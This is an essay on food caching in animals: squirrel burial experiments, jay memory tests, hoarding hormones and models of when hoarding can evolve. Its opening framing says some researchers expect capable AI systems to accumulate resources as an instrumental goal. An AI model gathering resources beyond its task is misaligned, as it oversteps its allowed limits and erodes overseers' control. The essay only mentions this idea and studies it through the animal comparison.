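# Food caching and future planning in animals, and what they suggest about resource accumulation in AI

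## Three explanations of why an animal stores food

A squirrel that buries a nut in autumn is storing food that it does not need that day and may not dig up for months. The nut can keep it alive in winter, when the trees are bare. Whether the squirrel is planning, as a person who did the same would be, depends on what makes it bury the nut. There are three main explanations. Natural selection may have built the habit into squirrels, this particular squirrel may have learned that burying nuts provides food later, or it may foresee a hungry winter.

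A similar question comes up about artificial intelligence (AI), because some researchers expect capable AI systems to gather resources as an instrumental goal, meaning one pursued because it helps achieve another goal. Resource accumulation is gathering more of something useful than one needs now, whatever the mechanism. An AI system might do this through foresight or through a habit in its trained policy, the mapping from situations to actions that training has produced. Researchers have worked longest on telling such mechanisms apart in animals.

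Caching, or hoarding, is the storing of food for later use. O'Hagan, Donley and colleagues (2025), in *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food*, distinguish two ways of caching. Hamsters and bees bring everything to one central larder, which they can defend. Scatter hoarders hide one or a few items in each of many places, so a thief who finds one hiding place does not get everything. *Food Availability and Animal Space Use Both Determine Cache Density* (2013), a study of Eurasian red squirrels, reports that wider spacing reduces theft but requires more energy from the squirrel.

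Researchers have studied squirrels, rats, tits and chickadees, but they have paid most attention to the crow family (the corvids, which include ravens, jays and nutcrackers). A jay or nutcracker may use hundreds of hiding places in a season and depends on memory to find them again. The most famous laboratory bird is the California scrub jay, a blue and grey jay from western North America. Most of the classic experiments were published under the name western scrub jay, which used to cover both this bird and a close relative, Woodhouse's scrub jay. *Remembering the “when”* (2026) uses the current name. Research on great apes instead tests whether they will save a tool for later.

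An instinct is behaviour that develops reliably even in individuals that have never experienced its benefit, because selection has shaped the mechanism that produces it. The mechanism can be simple. Black-capped chickadees, for example, hoard more when the days get shorter, and a bird can respond to day length in this way without knowing why short days matter.

O'Hagan and colleagues also show that storing food can be only loosely tied to wanting to eat it. They soaked some pieces of peanut in bitter quinine and others in water, and offered both to coal tits, small songbirds that scatter their stores. In the first experiment, with seven birds, the tits finished 71% of the plain pieces they took and 22% of the bitter ones. Of the pieces they did not finish, they hid the bitter ones just as often as the plain ones. The researchers call hoarding compulsive and automatic. That is a little strong,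 because taste made some difference in a second experiment, with six birds and larger pieces, where the tits hid 89% of the unfinished plain pieces but only 64% of the bitter ones. Half an hour later, with no other food in sight, they ate some of the bitter pieces they had stored. An animal that plans ahead might well store bad food for a time when there is nothing better. Instinct is still the simplest explanation, but the experiments cannot rule out the others.

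Associative learning changes behaviour by linking stimuli, actions and outcomes through experience, without simulating the future. A squirrel buries a nut, later finds and eats it, and the meal strengthens the tendency to bury. But weeks may separate the burying from the meal, which makes it harder to explain how one reinforces the other. One proposed explanation is mnemonic association, in which the animal remembers hiding the food when it recovers it, and so learns that hiding it led to a meal. Another learning process, conditioned reinforcement, matters more for tools. A neutral object gains value because it has regularly preceded a reward, so an ape might keep a tool because it likes having it, without planning to use it later.

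Some possible mechanisms are hard to classify as either instinct or learning. One is compensatory caching, a tendency to store a food where that food has been scarce. The tendency might be inborn, while the animal learns from experience where the food has been scarce. The animal doesn't need to expect anything about the future.

Foresight is choosing an action now because of a represented future situation, including a need the animal does not currently feel. On this account, the squirrel buries the nut because it has in mind, in some form, a time when food is short. The causal link is the demanding part, since a squirrel could conceivably picture winter and bury nuts without the two being connected.

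### Evolved function and immediate mechanism

The common question "selection or foresight?" combines two questions: why squirrels evolved whatever makes them bury nuts, and how it works in a squirrel today. *Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse, 2018) traces the distinction to the biologist Ernst Mayr, who separated evolutionary explanations from "proximate" ones, about immediate causes. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen divided each kind in two. A full account of nut burying would describe the mechanism that triggers it and how that mechanism develops in a young squirrel. It would also cover the history of the behaviour in the squirrel's ancestors and its effect on their survival and reproduction.

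Mayr's example, which *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* (2016) retells, was a warbler that set off south from New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. It went because its ancestors inherited the same behaviour and reproduced successfully. The warbler need not have any goal, let alone that of reproducing. *More on how and why* (2013) criticises Mayr's term "ultimate causation" because the biologists who defend it disagree about whether it means function, history or something else. The paper still argues for keeping cause, function and evolutionary history separate, and that distinction is enough for the squirrel question.

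Instinct, learning and foresight are rival explanations of the immediate mechanism that leads an animal to store food. Natural selection is compatible with all three, because it can produce an animal that hides nuts when the days shorten, one that learns where hiding food works, or one that imagines the winter. In *The evolution of foresight* (2007), the psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis describe when each is useful. A fixed predisposition works well while the seasons keep their pattern and badly if the climate shifts. Learning lets an individual adapt to changes within its own lifetime, and imagining particular events helps in situations that neither the animal nor its ancestors have met. Suddendorf and Corballis also point out that a clever behaviour can become instinctive if it stays useful, because selection may favour descendants that produce it more reliably and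 with less effort.

Judging by the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, an organism can prepare quite a lot for the future without representing it at all. As the bacterium travels down a mammal's intestine, it encounters the sugar lactose first and then the sugar maltose, about three hours later according to *Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis* (2019). Lactose switches on the genes for digesting both sugars, so the enzymes for digesting maltose are already there when the bacterium reaches the maltose.

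Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, looked for this kind of anticipation in *E. coli* and in yeast. They found that exposure to the stimulus that usually comes first in nature made the organisms fitter when the later one arrived. Early stimuli switch on genes for dealing with later ones, but later stimuli switch on only the genes needed to deal with themselves. The researchers also found that bacteria that had lived for many generations on lactose, with no maltose to follow, had lost the early response. The Weizmann Institute's *It Pays to Plan Ahead* compares this to Pavlov's dogs, which stopped salivating at the bell once the food stopped coming. The two cases are alike, but the bacterial population changed over several months without any single bacterium unlearning anything, presumably because cells that didn't waste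 resources on maltose enzymes outgrew those that did.

Anticipation of this sort is limited by the disadvantages it brings. In *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos (2022) used the layout of seven nutrients in the gut to predict which ones would switch on the genes for which others. About 67% of the predicted responses appeared. Galactose was an exception, since it also comes before maltose but shuts the maltose genes down. By inducing random mutations, they obtained bacteria that did switch on the maltose genes in galactose, but these did 12% to 20% worse than the ordinary strain in direct competition. Evidently this form of preparation could have evolved, but it would have left the bacteria worse off.

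Few people would credit a bacterium with foresight, but for animals with brains there is an intermediate explanation. Danón (2026), in *Animal Thought*, describes the philosopher Ruth Millikan's idea of representations that describe a situation and direct a response to it at once. They can concern events distant in time, but only a present cue can trigger them. A squirrel with such a state would in a sense represent the coming winter whenever the days grew shorter, but could not consider winter in June. This falls short of foresight as defined here because the cue determines what the squirrel does.

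### What each explanation predicts

All three mechanisms lead an animal to store food under ordinary conditions. They produce different behavior when an experimenter changes what the animal has experienced, what it wants, or what it will need. The table gives the pure form of each explanation.

| Case | Instinct | Associative learning | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animal has never experienced scarcity | Stores anyway, once the usual trigger appears | Does not store until storing has paid off | Stores only if it has some other way of knowing that food will run short |
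| The store no longer pays | Goes on storing while the trigger lasts | Stores less as losses mount | Stops, or moves the store, once it knows the food will be gone |
| The future need conflicts with present appetite | Follows the trigger or the present appetite | Follows the present appetite, or whatever paid off before in that setting | Stores what it will want later |
| The need is of a wholly new kind | Makes no preparation | Makes none until it has experience of the new case | Can prepare on the first occasion |

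Squirrels store food before they have seen a winter, which Suddendorf, Redshaw and Bulley, in *Instinct vs. Insight* (2022), take as a sign of instinct. As an example of storing that no longer benefits the animal, Suddendorf and Corballis cite an experiment in which rats kept caching food in parts of a maze where it repeatedly spoiled or disappeared, even though they avoided those places when collecting food. The rats had therefore learned something about the bad locations, but this affected only where they searched for food, not where they stored it.

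That result counts against the view that the rats were providing for later. It is much weaker evidence about whether rats can plan in other matters, because an animal may have foresight and still store food by instinct. How quickly an animal changes its habits is also a poor guide to whether it has foresight, since some learning is very fast and a quick change may involve no thought of the future.

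A conflicting or new need makes a better test, but an animal can still apply what it learned in a similar case. Suddendorf and Corballis would therefore rule out chance, innate predispositions, learned routines, general knowledge and any combination of these before crediting an animal with imagining the future. They would also prefer tasks outside the species' normal behavior, which for a jay means something other than hiding food.

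### Mental time travel and the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis

The terms of this debate come largely from research on human memory. In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished semantic memory, which holds general knowledge, from episodic memory, which holds events from one's own past. *Episodic memory in animals?* (Zentall, 2025) gives the example of a rat about to press a lever, which may know that pressing brings food without remembering ever having pressed it. Tulving first defined episodic memory by its content, roughly what happened, where and when. He later made conscious re-experiencing essential to it, which an animal without language has no obvious way to show.

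In *Mental Time Travel and the Evolution of the Human Mind* (1997), Suddendorf and Corballis extended the idea to the future. They argued that mental time travel, their term for reliving past events and imagining possible future ones, is uniquely human. In a later review, they list reasons for treating the two as one ability. Amnesic patients who cannot say what happened yesterday also cannot say what might happen tomorrow, and children begin to answer both questions accurately at around age four. On this view, the purpose of remembering particular events is to provide material for imagining future ones.

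Researchers on animals mostly went back to Tulving's earlier definition. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson reported that scrub jays searched for worms, their favourite food, four hours after hiding them, but much less after 124 hours, because they had learned that worms rot by then. Clayton and Dickinson called this episodic-like memory, meaning behaviour that shows memory of what happened, where and when, whether or not the animal consciously recollects it. They were right to be cautious about recollection because, as Zentall points out, a person can know that the Declaration of Independence was signed in Philadelphia on 4 July 1776 without remembering the signing. A jay might also judge whether a worm is still edible by how far its memory of the worm has faded. *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* (2025) replies that later experiments ruled out several simpler accounts,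 for instance by showing that jays also remember when to look for food that improves with keeping.

How much this matters for foresight is open to dispute. Collaro, Barton and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring episodic memory and mental time travel*, argue that an animal can have episodic memory without projecting itself through time. *The recursive grammar of mental time travel* (2024) describes a more modest possibility, taken from the philosopher Christoph Hoerl and the psychologist Teresa McCormack. An animal might keep an up-to-date picture of its surroundings, including things out of sight, without representing anything as past or future. The jay would then know only that the worms over there are bad.

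The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis offers a sharper criterion for thinking about the future. It holds that only humans can act for a future need that conflicts with their present motivation. Suddendorf and Corballis named it in 1997 after Wolfgang Köhler, who had concluded from his work with chimpanzees that they live in a narrow stretch of time, and after Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler, who made the limit explicit. Suddendorf and Corballis illustrate the hypothesis by noting that a human with a full belly, unlike a lion with one, may still be a threat to nearby zebras.

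The hypothesis allows animals to plan a good deal for a need they already feel. A chimpanzee named Julia could work out which key to take first in a chain of locked boxes, looking up to five steps ahead, but she wanted the food throughout. Chimpanzees that trim sticks in one place to fish for termites in another may also be acting on a present appetite. Suddendorf asked 73 primatologists and other specialists for observations that went further. Only five offered any, and he and Corballis found none of these observations clear. They thought an anecdote from Arnhem Zoo was more compelling. On a November morning, the chimpanzee Franje gathered straw from her indoor cage and carried it outside for a nest before she could have felt the cold. A single story with no further details could not settle the question. They also admitted that "drive" and "need" had no clear definition.

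Tulving proposed the "spoon test", named after an Estonian tale that *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* (2024) retells. A girl dreams of a pudding she cannot eat because she has no spoon, and the next night she goes to bed with a spoon under her pillow. An animal passes the test if it obtains a tool in one place for later use in another, with a specific future need in mind and no present cue to prompt it. Ruling out a present desire is the hard part, since an ape that saves a tool for getting grapes may already want grapes. *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking* (Thom and Clayton, 2015) calls refuting the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis the gold standard in research on animal planning.

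Squirrels that store nuts appear to contradict the hypothesis that animals cannot plan for future needs. Suddendorf and Corballis accept that many species secure future needs by caching food, but they answer that this behaviour is largely instinctive and that experience adjusts it only within narrow limits. They say the hypothesis may still hold for flexible behaviour that is not instinctive. This is a reasonable reply for squirrels, but it makes experiments with caching birds hard to interpret, because a sceptic can attribute almost any success to a specialised adaptation for storing food. The well-known experiment in which scrub jays stored food where they expected to get no breakfast has this problem. Suddendorf and Corballis say their view would be weakened if the same animal prepared for hunger, thirst and cold, in different places and over different lengths of time.

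## Rearing experiments, hormones and selection in the wild

Some of the strongest evidence that an animal can cache food without foresight comes from squirrels that had never held a nut. If such a squirrel buries its first nut properly, neither practice nor the memory of going hungry in winter can explain the skill.

### Squirrels that had never held a nut

Lernhelfer's *Kaspar-Hauser-Versuche*, an entry in a German school encyclopedia, describes the basic experiment, in which researchers reared squirrels alone on powdered food and then offered them a nut. The squirrels scraped at the ground, laid the nut down, covered it and tamped the soil, in the same order as an experienced squirrel. Textbook accounts add that squirrels did much the same on a bare floor. They scratched at the hard surface, pushed the nut into a corner with their snouts and made covering movements over it with their forepaws.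 They did this even though the nut stayed in plain view, which suggests that they were not trying to conceal it.

The Austrian ethologist Eibl-Eibesfeldt (1956), in *Über die ontogenetische Entwicklung der Technik des Nüsseöffnens vom Eichhörnchen*, followed 21 captive red squirrels as they learned to open hazelnuts. The squirrels could turn the nut in their paws, gnaw it and lever with their teeth without practice, but they had to learn to combine these movements. Beginners gnawed all over the shell until it broke somewhere. Eventually, 20 of the 21 cut a groove up to the tip on each of two opposite sides and split the nut in half.

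Squirrels learn to split hazelnuts, though anyone who saw only the adults would probably take the method for an instinct. Four squirrels that got their first hazelnuts as adults began by gnawing holes, and took three or four weeks to learn to split them. They were led to this method by the structure of the nut, which is easier to gnaw along the fibres than across them and has a shallow natural furrow that gives the teeth a hold. A whole species can therefore share a behaviour that each member has to learn, which is why the burying experiment needed squirrels with no experience of nuts.

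Eibl-Eibesfeldt also offered the squirrels imitation nuts of wood, glass and cardboard. They turned and gnawed these too, and lost interest in cubes sooner than in nut-shaped objects that were easy to turn. With experience they learned to leave most useless objects alone, but even experienced squirrels could not resist glass nuts. Tame ones regularly stole ornaments from the Christmas tree and hid them as they would nuts. A glass ball meets no obvious future need, so the theft makes more sense if a smooth, round object of about the right size is enough to start the behaviour.

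Ethologists call a sequence of this kind a fixed action pattern. It takes much the same form in every member of the species and tends to run to the end once a stimulus triggers it. Suddendorf and colleagues give the standard example of a greylag goose that sees an egg outside her nest. She stretches her neck over the egg and rolls it back with the underside of her bill, swaying her head to keep it on course. If someone takes the egg away halfway through, she finishes the movement without it. Geese will also retrieve cube-shaped toys. The squirrel on the bare floor is similar, except that it still has the nut and lacks only the soil. The closing movements are more fixed than the behavior that leads up to them, because a squirrel in a park still has to choose which nut to bury and where.

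### What rearing in isolation can show

A deprivation experiment withholds some kind of experience and checks whether the behaviour develops anyway. German-speaking ethologists named it after Kaspar Hauser, a youth who appeared in Nuremberg in 1828 and claimed to have grown up in a dark cell. If the behaviour does develop, the experiment shows only that the animal did not need the experience that the researchers withheld. These squirrels needed neither practice with nuts nor an older squirrel to copy, but they had still used their paws and teeth for other things. In 1953 the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman raised the general objection that an animal reared alone can still learn from its own body and its cage, so isolation cannot prove that a behaviour owes nothing to experience.

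This is right, but it weakens the squirrel case less than it may seem to. Lorenz (1965), in *Evolution and Modification of Behavior*, distinguishes two processes that fit behaviour to the world, the evolutionary history of the species and modification during the individual's life. In the squirrel, we need to explain how a sequence of movements came to suit the task of burying a nut. General experience of having paws might well be necessary for this, but it could hardly teach a squirrel to scrape, deposit the nut and tamp in that order.

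If the squirrels had buried nothing, the result would have been much harder to interpret, because a squirrel that ignored the nut might have lacked the instinct or been too disturbed by isolation to show it. Lernhelfer criticises isolation experiments because the conditions are completely unnatural and cause the animals serious psychological harm.

According to *Development of cognition in corvids*, a 2026 review, young ravens and California scrub jays start putting objects into things and pushing them partly out of sight before they can retrieve a fully hidden item by themselves. At that age, these movements cannot yet get them food. They cache successfully only from around the time they can find hidden objects, so successful caching may depend on both an early motor habit and a later understanding of where things have gone.

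A squirrel in its fifth autumn may well expect winter, but it does not need that expectation to bury food. Evidence of foresight would therefore have to come from some feature of its caching that instinct does not explain.

### Hunger signals and day length

Researchers have used hamsters to learn what triggers hoarding on a particular day. Rats and mice usually eat more after a fast. Siberian hamsters eat only slightly more, if at all, but carry far more food home, so researchers can study hoarding separately from eating. *Neuroendocrine regulation of appetitive ingestive behavior* (Keen-Rhinehart, Ondek and Schneider, 2013) reviews two decades of this work.

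When a hamster goes without food, the level of ghrelin, a stomach hormone, rises in its blood. Ghrelin stimulates cells in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, that release two appetite-promoting substances, neuropeptide Y and agouti-related protein (AgRP). In one experiment, researchers gave hamsters enough ghrelin to match the level after a 48-hour fast. The hamsters ate a little more at first, then hoarded far more than usual for a long time. Neuropeptide Y or AgRP delivered directly to the brain also increased hoarding a lot but eating only a little. Leptin, a hormone that reflects the body's fat stores, reduced the extra hoarding that followed a fast or a dose of ghrelin.

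The injections did not change the hamsters' food supply or their prospects, so a hamster that stored food because it had worked out that food would run short should have had no new reason to store any. An injection might make a hamster feel hungry, and the hunger might then make it worry about tomorrow, but the results can be explained without that extra step.

The brain also controls hoarding partly separately from eating. Neuropeptide Y increases eating through Y5 receptors and hoarding through Y1 receptors. Damage to the arcuate nucleus, the part of the hypothalamus that many researchers regard as the hub of appetite, weakens neuropeptide Y's effect on eating but not on hoarding. After a combined injection of neuropeptide Y and AgRP, eating increased within an hour, while hoarding increased only 4 to 14 hours later. Together, the two substances increased hoarding even at doses too small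 to work alone.

These signals cannot fully explain hoarding, because drugs that block ghrelin reduce the hoarding that follows a fast but do not eliminate it. Experience or reward may also contribute. In Mongolian gerbils, hoarding activates cells involved in making dopamine, a chemical messenger important in reward. Keen-Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that habitual hoarders may find hoarding especially rewarding, though they acknowledge that the evidence is still thin. If they are right, this would help with the biggest problem for the learning explanation, the long gap between hiding food and eating it, because an animal that enjoys storing food does not have to connect the act with a meal weeks later.

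The response to shortage differs between species. *Increased Feeding and Food Hoarding following Food Deprivation* reports both responses in Brandt's voles and suggests that this compensation may be a "hard-wired" mechanism for restoring energy balance. In coal tits, ghrelin injections reduced hoarding, the opposite of their effect in hamsters. O'Hagan and colleagues cite a study in which ghrelin had no effect on hoarding in black-capped chickadees. Birds and rodents evidently do not share a single hormonal control for hoarding.

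Hormonal control of storing is compatible with foresight. People can plan, and they still buy more groceries when they shop hungry. The hamster work shows that a present bodily state is enough to drive storing. This also makes hamsters a poor counterexample to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, since a hungry hamster that stores more food is acting in line with its present need.

Black-capped chickadees hoard more on short days whether or not their bodies can respond to the breeding season, which suggests that sex hormones are not responsible. Short days may increase hoarding by leaving less time to feed, but O'Hagan and colleagues consider the evidence for this ambiguous. Mountain chickadees also hoarded more when researchers moderately raised their corticosterone, a stress hormone that helps the body draw on its energy reserves. An unpredictable food supply raises corticosterone naturally in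 this species, but short days with plenty of food do not, so day length must affect hoarding in some other way.

O'Hagan and colleagues propose a simple explanation of why tits hoard mostly in autumn. They suggest that the urge to hoard stays high throughout the cold months and that a bird acts on whichever urge is strongest. In autumn food is abundant, so a bird soon satisfies its appetite and hides the rest. In winter the urge to hoard is just as strong, but the bird finds so little food that it eats nearly all of it. The birds would then store food at the right time of year without having to sense the season. The proposal predicts that tits given plenty of food in late winter should start hoarding intensely again. Observations at garden feeders fit this prediction, but nobody has yet done the controlled experiment.

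### When hoarding can evolve

An urge to hoard can spread only if it benefits the hoarder, and that benefit is not obvious. A squirrel spends time and energy burying a nut, which a neighbour that buries nothing can then dig up and eat. In 1978 the biologists Malte Andersson and John Krebs published a model of when hoarding can evolve despite such theft.

The argument needs only four quantities. Let C be the cost of making a store and G the gain from eating it later, both measured by their effect on survival and reproduction. Let pₕ be the probability that the hoarder recovers its own store, and pₛ the probability that a particular other member of the group gets it. On average the hoarder makes pₕG − C from the store, and a neighbour that stores nothing makes pₛG. Each of them can also raid the stores of third parties, but they do so with equal success, so this cancels out of the comparison.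 The hoarder does better than the neighbour when

pₕ − pₛ > C/G

Suppose that in a group of three, a store is worth 10 units and takes 1 unit to make, so C/G is 0.1. If the hoarder has a 40% chance of recovering the store and each neighbour has a 10% chance, the difference is 0.3, and the hoarder gains 3 units on average while each neighbour gains 1. If the neighbours become expert thieves, with a 30% chance each against the hoarder's 35%, the difference is only 0.05. The hoarder then gains 2.5 units on average, while each neighbour gains 3. The hoarder therefore does better than its neighbours only if its advantage in finding the store is large enough to offset the unit it used to make it.

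Smulders (1998), in *A game theoretical model of the evolution of food hoarding*, however, found that hoarding can spread in group-living birds such as tits even if hoarders have no memory or other special way of retrieving food. The second example suggests how this could happen. The hoarder did worse than its two neighbours but was still 2.5 units better off than if it had stored nothing. If its descendants compete mainly with birds from other groups, where perhaps no bird stores food, that gain could matter more than the food its neighbours got without storing any. Whether hoarders need an advantage in recovering food therefore depends partly on which birds they compete with.

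Theft matters on either view. Careau (2007) cites Andersson and Krebs for the general point that hoarding benefits an animal less when others recover the food. In a model by Lucas, Pravosudov and Zielinski (2001), birds without a safe refuge should cache less as theft increases and stop caching at the highest theft rates.

Real squirrels seem to have the advantage that Andersson and Krebs required. Jacobs (1991) let eight hand-raised grey squirrels bury hazelnuts one at a time in a large outdoor arena. Between 2 and 12 days later, each squirrel returned to the arena, which now held fresh nuts in its own hiding places and in an equal number of places other squirrels had chosen. The squirrels recovered more nuts from their own places, and the difference is close to a direct measurement of pₕ − pₛ. Because the nuts were fresh, the squirrels were probably not just following the smell of nuts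 they had handled. Scientific American describes a later experiment in which grey squirrels remembered up to 24 hiding places for as long as two months. They dug in different places when researchers moved the flags beside the caches, so they were apparently using landmarks.

Recovering stored food also seems to matter for survival. Eurasian red squirrels that recovered many stored seeds gained weight and were more likely to survive the spring breeding season, and females that spent more time recovering food tended to wean more young over their lives. Healthier squirrels might do better at all of these things, so the correlation does not prove that stored food caused the benefits.

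The inequality does not include what the hoarder knows or intends. Selection would favour an animal that buries nuts compulsively and remembers where they are, or one that merely buries them along paths it will use anyway.

### Memory and survival in mountain chickadees

If memory gives hoarders their advantage, selection should favour better memory wherever birds depend heavily on their stores. Vladimir Pravosudov and colleagues have tested this with mountain chickadees, small songbirds that stay in California's Sierra Nevada through the winter. Birds at high elevations face longer, snowier winters than those lower down. They also do better on spatial memory tests and have a larger hippocampus, a brain region important for such memory.

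To test wild birds without catching them each time, the researchers use groups of eight feeders that read an electronic tag on a bird's leg band when it lands. Only one of the eight opens for each bird, so at first the bird has to try them more or less at random. The researchers count how many wrong feeders it visits before reaching the right one. A bird with good spatial memory soon makes very few errors. The task resembles finding a store among many possible places, although the bird has not hidden the food itself.

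In 2019 the group reported that young high-elevation birds with better scores were more likely to survive to the following year. A 2024 study followed 227 birds over their lifetimes and found that those with better spatial learning and memory lived longer. Females also laid larger clutches and raised larger broods when their mates had performed well at the feeders. *Winter work shows it really pays to be a smart mountain chickadee* (Pennisi, 2026) describes newer findings that the better performers keep their abilities into old age, produce more young and have better gut bacteria.

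The last of these findings is a reason for caution. Good health might make a bird both learn faster and live longer, in which case good memory would be more a sign of health than a cause of survival. The difference between elevations makes selection on memory more plausible, because we would expect such a difference if harsh winters had weeded out forgetful birds over many generations. But nobody has randomly assigned good and bad memories to wild chickadees, so the case rests on several correlations that point the same way.

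Selection can change memory over generations only if some of the variation is genetic. In a 2022 study, Carrie Branch, Pravosudov and colleagues compared the genomes of wild chickadees whose memory scores ranged from best to worst. Differences in score were associated with differences in genes involved in nerve cell growth and the function of the hippocampus. These are candidate genes, and a statistical association does not show how any of them affects memory. It does support the view that the birds' scores depend on more than each bird's experience.

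The feeders in the chickadee work measure how well a bird learns and remembers a location, not whether it thinks about winter when it hides a seed. The work is often called evidence that intelligence is an advantage, which is fair if intelligence means this kind of learning and memory. A chickadee with an inherited compulsion to hide seeds and an excellent memory for where it put them would do well in both the feeder test and a Sierra winter. Selection seems to have improved the birds' ability to learn, so in this case the evolved mechanism is itself a learning mechanism.

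### Sorting, weighing and hiding from onlookers

Field studies show that fox squirrels and grey squirrels bury food more flexibly than the evidence so far might suggest. They adjust whether, where and how they bury a nut according to the nut itself, the season and the presence of other animals.

Preston and Jacobs, in *Mechanisms of Cache Decision Making in Fox Squirrels (Sciurus niger)*, handed nuts one at a time to wild squirrels on the UC Berkeley campus. In the first experiment, six squirrels given shelled nuts buried 29% of peanuts, 60% of hazelnuts and 83% of almonds, and ate the rest. In a second experiment, with fifteen squirrels, leaving the shell on raised the share buried from 29% to 51% for peanuts and from 36% to 63% for hazelnuts. This makes sense because a nut in its shell keeps longer and takes more time to eat.

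Preston and Jacobs also noticed what they call head flicks, quick sideways jerks of the head that squirrels make with a nut in the mouth. Squirrels did this before 58% of burials and 27% of meals. The researchers suggest that the movement lets the squirrel judge the nut's weight. *Fox Squirrels Match Food Assessment and Cache Effort to Value and Scarcity*, a 2014 study, also found that head flicks were associated with burying. The squirrels in that study buried 99% of hazelnuts in the autumn and 76% in the summer, but ate most of their peanuts in both seasons.

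Squirrels also don't bury nuts at random. Delgado and Jacobs (2017), in *Caching for where and what*, gave 45 fox squirrels 16 nuts each, four from each of four species, and mapped every burial by GPS. Some squirrels got the nuts one species at a time, and others got them in mixed order. Some always collected the next nut from the same spot, while the others, according to Scientific American, received it wherever they had buried the last one. Moran (2026), in *Grey squirrels with a rival nearby dug a hole*, reports that squirrels grouped their caches by species, but only when they collected all the nuts from one place.

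Delgado and Jacobs had predicted sorting of this kind because people remember a long list more easily when they break it into groups, which is called chunking. If squirrels do the same, they are organising their stores in a way that will help them later. But a record of where the squirrels put the nuts cannot by itself show that sorting made the nuts easier to find, or that the squirrels sorted them for that reason. Part of the sorting might come from a much simpler rule, which is to carry better nuts farther from wherever the squirrel got them. Nuts of one kind would then tend to end up at similar distances, and the sorting would be much less neat when the starting point kept moving, as it did in the condition where the sorting disappeared. Preston and Jacobs found that squirrels carried peanuts about 6 metres on average, almonds 10 and hazelnuts 13, although the differences were not statistically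 significant in that small sample.

Fake burial is the behaviour that looks most like planning. Moran describes a 2008 study in which Michael Steele and colleagues watched grey squirrels in more than 500 trials in Pennsylvania and observed a second population in Connecticut and Massachusetts. In about 13% of caching events, the squirrel dug a hole, pretended to bury a nut and covered the hole with the nut still in its mouth. Fake burials became more common when another squirrel was close, and they made it harder for a person playing the thief to find the real nut.

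Moran rightly points out that a behaviour can have a strategic effect without a strategic intention, so a squirrel that digs an empty hole may not want its rival to dig in the wrong place. The empty holes may also have another explanation. Preston and Jacobs counted something similar in fox squirrels, a "dig" in which the squirrel stops with a nut in its mouth, starts digging and then moves on. Digs also increased when more squirrels were around, but Preston and Jacobs treated them as a measure of the effort that goes into a cache. A squirrel might leave a hole unfinished because it did not like the soil or because a rival had made it nervous. It is harder to explain in this way why a squirrel would cover an empty hole, so Steele's observations are stronger evidence of deception than a count of holes would be. Yet covering an empty hole also resembles the behaviour of the young squirrel on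 the bare floor, which went through its covering movements with no soil. Both could be fixed action patterns, and if an interrupted one happened to mislead thieves, selection could make it more frequent when other squirrels are around.

Lisa Leaver and colleagues, whose work Moran also describes, found that wild grey squirrels spaced their caches farther apart and tended to turn their backs when other squirrels were present. They did neither when crows and jays were present, although these birds also steal nuts. An animal that was thinking about theft should guard against any thief that could see it. The squirrels may have had good reason to ignore the birds if the birds took little, but we would expect a response that only other squirrels trigger if squirrels had evolved a sensitivity to each other.

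Learning also plays a part. Students of the biologist Sylvia Halkin gave peanuts to squirrels, watched where they buried them and dug the nuts up. The squirrels quickly began burying nuts under bushes where the students could not see, choosing muddy ground, digging several empty holes first or taking the nut up a tree. The laboratory rats, by contrast, went on caching where their food kept disappearing. Squirrels can evidently change how they store food after losing some of it, at least when they can watch the thief. Since the losses came first, learning from experience can explain the change.

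An instinct with many inputs could explain nearly everything else. A squirrel might bury a nut when it has eaten enough, when the nut is heavy and still in its shell, and when the season is right. It might carry better nuts farther, and turn away or dig more holes if another squirrel is near. These rules are complicated, but their complexity is poor evidence of foresight, because every input is available to the squirrel while it has the nut in its mouth. We know that a nut in its shell will keep until winter, but the squirrel only has to treat nuts with shells differently from nuts without them.

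None of these studies tested whether squirrels can prepare for a future need without a present cue or past loss to prompt them, so the studies cannot show that squirrels lack foresight. They do show how well an animal can prepare, and adjust its preparations to its circumstances, without any clear need for foresight.

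## Caching experiments with jays

Experiments with jays try to remove the present cues that could guide a squirrel storing a nut. Experimenters make the better choice depend on what will happen when the bird recovers its food, hours or days later, which it can know about only from its own past experience. If it still chooses well, it may be thinking ahead. Claims about planning therefore depend on what jays remember, which researchers studied first.

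### What a jay remembers about its stores

In Clayton and Dickinson's 1998 experiment, scrub jays hid food in sand-filled ice-cube trays, each surrounded by Lego bricks to make it easy to recognise. A clear cover closed one half of the tray during each of two sessions, 120 hours apart, so that a bird hid peanuts in one half and wax worms (moth larvae) in the other. Four hours after the second session, the bird got the tray back with both halves open. By then the worms had been buried for either 4 or 124 hours, depending on which food the bird had hidden first.

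One group had learned in training that worms were rotten after 124 hours. For the test, the experimenters removed all the food and changed the sand, leaving no food for the birds to see or smell. In this group, 80% of the birds searched the worm side first when the worms would have been 4 hours old, and all of them searched the peanut side first when the worms would have been 124 hours old.

A second group had never found a rotten worm, because the experimenters always replaced the old worms with fresh ones before recovery. These birds all started on the worm side after either interval, so the first group cannot have switched to peanuts just because jays forget worms sooner. For a third group, the old worms were gone by recovery, as if stolen. These birds fell between the other two groups, with 29% starting on the peanut side after the long interval.

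A later experiment tested whether jays can apply new information to food they have already hidden. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, call it one of the most demanding memory tests given to birds. The jays hid peanuts and crickets in a different tray on each of three days. They knew from earlier trials that crickets were still fresh after three days. But when they got the first tray back on the fourth day and the second on the fifth, the crickets were rotten. When they got the third tray back on the sixth day, they searched less for crickets than for peanuts. They had hidden that tray's crickets before learning that crickets could spoil so soon, so they must have combined the new fact with an older memory. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* adds that a jay must remember the what, where and when of an event together,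 or it could not distinguish two occasions when it hid the same food in the same place.

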